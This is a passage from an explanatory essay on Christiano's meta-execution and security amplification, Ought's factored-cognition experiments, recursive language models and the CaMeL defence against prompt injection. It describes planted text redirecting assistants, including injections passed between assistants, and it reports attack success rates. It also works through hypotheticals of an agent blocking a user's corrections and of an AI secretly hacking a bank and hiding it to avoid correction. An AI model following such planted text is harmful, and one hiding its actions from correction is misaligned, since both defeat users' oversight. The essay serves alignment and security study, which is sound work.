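In his example of the latter, an agent asks two questions that look harmless. It first asks what the user wants and gets back a description of the user's values. It then asks which behaviour would be best according to those values. The description is bound to be somewhat wrong, and the behaviour that best serves a wrong description may include stopping the user from correcting it. In the discussion of Wei Dai's *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018), Christiano suggested asking instead what the agent should do, given that this is its best guess at the user's values. That wording preserves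 the uncertainty about the user's values, which is the reason to leave the user in charge. The original wording can cause trouble even when no agent is under attack, and making the questions smaller doesn't fix it, so somebody has to know which ways of splitting a question are dangerous.

Christiano also worried that ideas would spread through the group because they were good at spreading, and that some might come to work against the user. He thought applying reliability and security amplification to whole groups would probably solve this, but said the tools for analysing it were missing.

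A reader raised a related objection in 2018. Meta-execution can carry out any computation that a computer can, so an input might act as a program and lead the agents through a long series of steps, each harmless in itself, to a result that the attacker chose. Attackers in computer security do something similar when they build programs out of fragments of a victim's own code. The reader also credited Saunders with the point that agents that see only small pieces may be worse at noticing such an attack. The objection shows that keeping each agent safe is not enough to keep the system safe. It doesn't prove that the agents would follow an attacker's program, because they might refuse to run a program even though they are able to.

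### A defence that handles data by reference

Developers of AI assistants now face a practical version of the problem in prompt injection, where someone plants text in an email or web page to give new instructions to an assistant that reads it. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) proposes a defence called CaMeL, which builds on a pattern devised by the programmer Simon Willison. CaMeL partly resembles meta-execution, because the model that decides what to do handles untrusted text without reading it.

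CaMeL uses two language models. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes the design, a planning model receives the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. If the user asks for a summary of meeting notes to be sent to a colleague, the program finds the notes, has the second model summarise them, and sends the summary. The second model has no tools for taking actions. The planning model refers to the summary only by a name in its program, much as an agent in meta-execution uses a pointer. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from and who may read it, and checks these records against a set of rules before every action.

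The guarantee covers only the assistant's actions. Planted text can affect which of the program's existing branches the software follows, but it can't add a new one, and the rules can block actions such as sending private data to someone who has no right to it. The text may still fool the model that reads the notes, and the assistant may then deliver a misleading summary to the right person. Christiano wanted his system to judge arguments correctly as well as avoid forbidden actions.

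According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a standard set of tests for such assistants, while completing a comparable share of tasks. CaMeL does this by fixing the plan before anyone reads the untrusted text. Agents in meta-execution, by contrast, can open any pointer they hold and change course based on what they find, which lets them deal with surprises but gives an attacker a way to influence them.

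The guarantee also does not automatically hold when several protected assistants work together. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues showed in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) that an assistant may copy untrusted text into its request to another assistant, which then treats the text as trusted instructions. They fixed this by sending instructions and untrusted data through separate channels, so that the receiving planner also handles the data by reference. In their tests, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when each assistant had its own protection, and 0.0% with the separate channels. The assistants completed fewer tasks under the stricter rules, but the loss was modest for the strongest models.

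## Can questions small enough to be safe still add up to competent help?

Meta-execution protects agents by showing each of them very little. In his 2018 sequel, *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano tried to work out how little they must see to stay safe, and whether they can still do useful work under that limit.

Christiano supposed that every question has a measurable complexity, and that a group of agents can answer a complicated question by splitting it into simpler ones until it reaches basic questions that nobody can split further. If the simplest attack on one agent is more complex than those basic questions, the group can break any input that might contain an attack into pieces too simple to contain one. The simplest attack on the group is then more complex than the simplest one on a single agent. Building a new group out of such groups raises that complexity again,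 and he hoped that eventually no attack would be simple enough for anyone to find.

Meta-execution provides the method for splitting questions. The argument also requires a measure of complexity, a reason to think that splitting makes questions simpler, and evidence that the basic questions are safe. Finally, it requires that a group of corrigible agents be corrigible as a whole.

### Measuring complexity

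Christiano's measure starts with a well-meaning person who picks a question at random. The person might type random characters or think of an event in their own life. Half the time, they instead pick a random question, imagine answering it, and choose one of the subquestions that come up. If µ(Q) is the probability that this process produces the question Q, the complexity of Q is

k(Q) = −log µ(Q).

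A question that comes up once in 1,024 tries has a complexity of 10 bits (the base-2 logarithm of 1,024). A long text designed to corrupt its reader should be very complex, because a benign process would almost never produce it.

A subquestion tends to be simpler than the question it came from if it could also have come from many others. "When did [a] happen?" might come up when someone asks whether [a] helped cause the Great Depression, or whether [a] was a consequence of the Spanish flu. Each possible parent question adds to the chance of producing the subquestion. If every parent Qᵢ has N subquestions, that chance is at least

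Σ µ(Qᵢ) / 2N,

where the 2 reflects the fact that the process picks a subquestion only half the time. With N = 16, it takes 32 equally likely parents to guarantee that the subquestion is as probable as any one of them. A subquestion must therefore discard about 5 bits of information about its parent, since 2⁵ = 32. With 64 equally likely parents, it is at least twice as probable as each parent, which makes it at least 1 bit simpler.

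Pointers help discard information, because "when did [a] happen?" reads the same whichever event [a] stands for. But a subquestion that quotes an unusual passage in full almost certainly came from a question about that passage, so the formula doesn't guarantee that the subquestion is simpler than the original question.

Christiano wrote that there was "no way" this was the right definition. He thought a better definition would need a way of splitting questions so that every small set of questions has many links to questions outside it. Otherwise, presumably, an attacker could look for a cluster of questions that mostly lead back to one another and never get much simpler.

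### How small is safe?

People could partly check whether simple questions are safe by generating a great many and looking for attacks. Christiano imagined ten people who each produce a question every 30 seconds, 40 hours a week. They would produce about 2 million a year, so 100 million questions would take 50 years. But they could generate questions in batches and test only the suspicious ones. He also guessed that even a slightly targeted search would find attacks 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling, which would cut the 50 years to between three weeks and five years.

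Christiano felt fairly safe assuming that 10⁸ random questions would contain no attack on a careful, well-briefed person, and fairly unsafe assuming the same of 10³⁰. He didn't know where between those numbers attacks would start to appear, so by his measure the simplest attack would have a complexity between about 27 and 100 bits. These figures are intuitions, and he reported no search for attacks. A search that found nothing wouldn't be conclusive, since a question with a probability of 1 in 10⁸ has a 37% chance of never appearing in 10⁸ draws.

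William Saunders worked out that the range from 10⁸ to 10³⁰ corresponds roughly to phrases of two to seven words from a vocabulary of 10,000, or to 10 to 38 words of typical English, which is more predictable. He called an overseer who sees only inputs from such a limited set "low-bandwidth". A "high-bandwidth" overseer has between 15 minutes and a day to read as much of the input as they can.

Because the set of small inputs is finite, developers could in principle record the person's answer to each one and replace the person with a lookup table. Saunders concluded that anyone who doubts that many copies of a lookup table could do a task should also doubt that a low-bandwidth overseer could. The table would need what Christiano calls universality, meaning that enough copies working together should be able to become arbitrarily smart rather than getting stuck at some level. He gave even odds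 that amplification, if it works well at all, would use a small core of reasoning that people understand explicitly rather than a messy one learned from humans.

A few small steps can add up to any computation, but this doesn't show that they can add up to good judgement. The research nonprofit Ought (2018) built a program that records how people answer questions and reuses their answers. An engineer there used it to evaluate two short expressions in the lambda calculus, a minimal language that can express any computation. From the answers recorded for those two examples, the program could evaluate every other expression automatically, including ones that never finish. The result also supports the 2018 objection that an input could act as an attacker's program, because this system runs any expression it receives.

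### A translator who never sees the sentence

Some human abilities are lost when a task is split into small pieces. Wei Dai, a frequent critic of the scheme, gave translation as an example. Someone who has read many French sentences alongside their English versions may translate well without being able to explain how, and can use that knowledge only by looking at a sentence. Under meta-execution no translator sees the whole sentence, so the translation gets worse. After enough rounds, the system may have no knowledge of French left and be able to suggest only consulting a dictionary.

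Dai once asked Christiano how the system would interpret an English sentence about undisciplined children who couldn't sit still. Christiano proposed trying every way of cutting the sentence in two, listing the plausible meanings of each half, and asking what each pair of meanings could mean together. Dai had chosen the sentence because it was subtly ambiguous, and Christiano thought finding the second reading would take a much deeper tree of questions, and probably a search through a very large database or through similar meanings.

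Christiano accepted these losses. He called the result an "impoverished overseer", able to respond only to the billion most common questions. He proposed that the system get the missing knowledge from outside sources, including human experts, and weigh each source's usefulness against the risk of being corrupted by it. The danger would remain, but this approach may keep it separate from the problem of training the agent.

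He also had some evidence that small pieces can reproduce a skill that seems to depend on seeing the whole. In three informal rounds of a game, two debaters tried to convince a judge of what a picture showed. A debater might say that it showed a cat because it had pointed ears, then defend the claim about the ears by describing two lines that met at 60 degrees. If the debaters disagreed about a single pixel, the judge could look at it. Christiano believed the honest debater could win quite easily. Three rounds are thin evidence, though, and pictures are a favourable case because the pixels contain all the disputed facts, whereas translating a French sentence requires knowledge that isn't in the sentence.

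A translation system also has to learn from its mistakes. Training a neural network can adjust all the weights that contributed to an error. Dai didn't see how to find the faulty answer in a huge tree of small questions, since no agent in the tree sees enough to tell whether an intermediate result makes sense. Saunders suggested working backwards from the corrected final answer, asking at each step how the smaller answers should have differed. Christiano preferred to add the failure to a store of experience and trust the system to use it to make better decisions. He was wary of searching for trees of questions that happen to work well, because that would bring back the usual dangers of machine learning.

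Saunders thought all this changed the character of the proposal, because an AI with a low-bandwidth overseer would no longer learn to reason from humans in any ordinary sense. People would first have to work out how to reason explicitly, and the AI would learn from that.

### Incompetent or incorrigible?

Dai worried that splitting would also destroy the abilities that keep the system safe. Knowing what a request means, or how to help people while leaving them in control, may depend on knowledge people can't put into words. An overseer who sees a few words at a time would take requests too literally and miss ambiguities. Learning these things from outside experts runs into the original dilemma, because large questions might corrupt the experts and small ones wouldn't draw out what they know.

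Christiano gave the example of an AI whose user asks it to make money. The AI secretly hacks into the user's bank, not knowing that this is against the user's morals. He classed this as incompetence. The AI would be incorrigible if it hid the hack because it knew that the user would otherwise correct it. He thought developers could more plausibly rule out such deliberate evasion than every misunderstanding. He hoped to find a core of reasoning that never works against its user and gets better at understanding people as more copies work together.

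Much of the disagreement was about how well an AI must understand people to count as corrigible. Dai had thought Christiano required something near human ability, but said during the discussion that he had seriously misunderstood him. Christiano considered Dai's post a reasonable response to what he had published, though not a decisive objection, and admitted that he had no simple definition of corrigibility. Christiano's distinction is a good one, but it helps only if users can survive the remaining mistakes and find out about them so they can correct them.

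Saunders hoped that AI researchers could spend a long time training overseers to spot ambiguities. Dai replied that the overseers would then be "human transistors" carrying out an algorithm by hand, so it would be simpler to write the program. Christiano thought amplification could still make an extremely slow algorithm fast enough to compete with other AI, and that people answering even very small questions can express much more than hand-written code can.

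Christiano didn't expect good sense alone to keep a group of corrigible agents corrigible. He had illustrated the problem with the example of asking what the user wants and then what is best by those values. He was counting on theoretical progress to explain which kinds of optimisation are dangerous. For instance, an agent planning backwards from a goal should notice when one of its steps is to stop a human from interfering. He couldn't say exactly what else the overseer should do, and he expected that an overseer taking this care would need a larger tree of agents to reach the same performance.

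Christiano wanted a system that could compete with unaligned AI. A later commenter, apparently the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, thought a low-bandwidth overseer was unlikely to achieve this. The commenter preferred to handle harmful inputs with some form of filtering. The other person in the discussion recalled that Christiano had been evenly split between low-bandwidth and high-bandwidth overseers.

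### Experiments with people

Christiano had suggested testing meta-execution with people as the agents. His own trials in the dwimmer project left him ambivalent about whether meta-execution was a practical way to automate programming in the short term.

Ought, which Christiano worked with, ran larger tests of factored cognition, its term for solving hard problems through small contributions from people who don't know the big picture. In late 2018 it held seven one-hour online sessions with 7 to 10 participants each, mostly on reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, an American college entrance exam. Participants usually had 90 seconds for each piece of work. Questions that take one person 5 to 10 minutes took the group at least one or two hours, so it finished only a few. Ought hesitated to draw conclusions but said that factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly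 hard".

It also decided that limiting how much people read would work better than limiting their time, and suggested a cap of 400 characters. That is about 70 words, well above the 38 words that Saunders matched to Christiano's unsafe figure of 10³⁰, so success under this cap would not show that people can work with pieces small enough to be safe. Failure would be more informative because, as Saunders noted, if people can't split a task into large pieces, they can't split it into tiny ones either.

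In a second experiment, 103 programmers worked in relay on mathematical programming puzzles. Each person had ten minutes, then left their notes and code for the next. Goldhaber and Evans report in *Solving Math Problems by Relay* that the programmers started 40 puzzles and solved four in 48 hours of work, although one person could have solved a typical puzzle in 20 to 90 minutes. A chain of 41 people failed on one puzzle, probably because of a one-line bug that nobody found. One participant recalled making the most progress when an earlier player had left a self-contained task, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Goldhaber and Evans cautioned that most players were inexperienced and spread thinly across the puzzles. The experiment also tested short working times more than small questions, since players could read everything earlier players had left.

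A third experiment, described in a technical report by Ought (2020), dealt more directly with judging arguments in pieces. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and made a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false. The expert then supported the claim with smaller claims and quotations, and a second expert added quotations against it. Each judge saw one step of the argument and rated how likely it was to hold, and the claim passed only if every step passed.

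Judges who saw a claim without an argument did no better than chance. With two levels of argument, the method accepted 10 of 24 true claims and only 1 of 25 false ones, for an overall accuracy of 69%. But Ought chose the rule for combining ratings after seeing the data, and accuracy was only 55% under another rule. The results also couldn't show whether two levels of argument were better than one.

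Under a more lenient rule, nine false claims passed, and in eight of those cases judges had overlooked missing evidence. One false claim, that a film featured high-school activists, was supported by quotations calling the characters "kids" and "brats". Only details scattered across the review made clear that they were adults, so no short quotation could correct the impression. An expert's argument for a false claim is a mild version of the overly convincing arguments that concerned Christiano, and here showing judges less made them easier to mislead.

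Ought's *Factored Cognition* project page lists no later experiment of this kind with people. Its next entries, from September 2022, are a tutorial and a software tool for writing programs that combine many calls to a language model.

### Language models that call themselves

Language models now do something similar to handle very long texts. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) store the user's text as a variable in a programming environment instead of feeding it to the model. The variable works much like a pointer. The model writes code to inspect parts of the text, and can call itself on any piece it chooses. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a version of GPT-5-mini that called itself this way beat the larger GPT-5 on difficult tests with long texts, at a lower cost per question.

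Splitting a question further doesn't always help. In *Think, But Don't Overthink*, Wang (2026) tested the method with two openly available models. One level of calls improved accuracy on complex reasoning but reduced it on simple searches. When those calls could make further calls, the answers got worse, and in one case the running time rose from 3.6 to 344.5 seconds. Christiano's scheme would need far deeper trees of calls than those in Wang's tests.

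In theory, such systems are very powerful. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) proves that any problem a computer can solve has a recursive decomposition. If each call has working space S, the whole system can carry out a computation exponentially long in S, while an ordinary model would need a context of that length. As with Ought's lambda calculus, the proof is about what a system can compute once someone knows how to split the problem. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) studies how models can learn to split problems, with each call solving its subproblem separately and returning only the answer.

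This work supports the hope that agents can do well even if none of them reads the whole input. The pieces are meant to be short enough for the model to read accurately, but they are still much longer than a few words, so the work doesn't test security. A call that reads a planted instruction could include it in its answer, passing it to the call above. The tests measured whether answers were correct when nobody was trying to corrupt the model.

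### Why the discussion faded

A reader later commented on the republished security essay, asking why people rarely mentioned security amplification or meta-execution any more. The reader had searched LessWrong and found one passing reference in three years. The only person who replied thought the approach amounted to building a bureaucracy from well-behaved agents, and saw no reason why the bureaucracy would behave well.

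Christiano gave a different reason for changing direction in a December 2021 interview with Daniel Filan on the AI safety podcast AXRP, speaking about factored cognition in general. Splitting up the question of how tall the Eiffel Tower is will never produce the answer, because someone has to go and look. Neural networks learn huge numbers of such facts in training. People could in principle divide up the work of studying all the training data, but iterated amplification requires the finished AI to do those pieces of work itself, and it might not be able to.

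Christiano still wanted to split up tasks, but he now wanted to combine this with a separate search for what he called a reference manual. Training would search for the manual that most helped people make good predictions, and people would then use it when splitting up tasks. He told Filan that a manual in ordinary text wouldn't be enough, because a network can hold knowledge in a billion numbers that nobody could usefully put into words. By then he had mostly stopped writing code and was working on the problem at a whiteboard.
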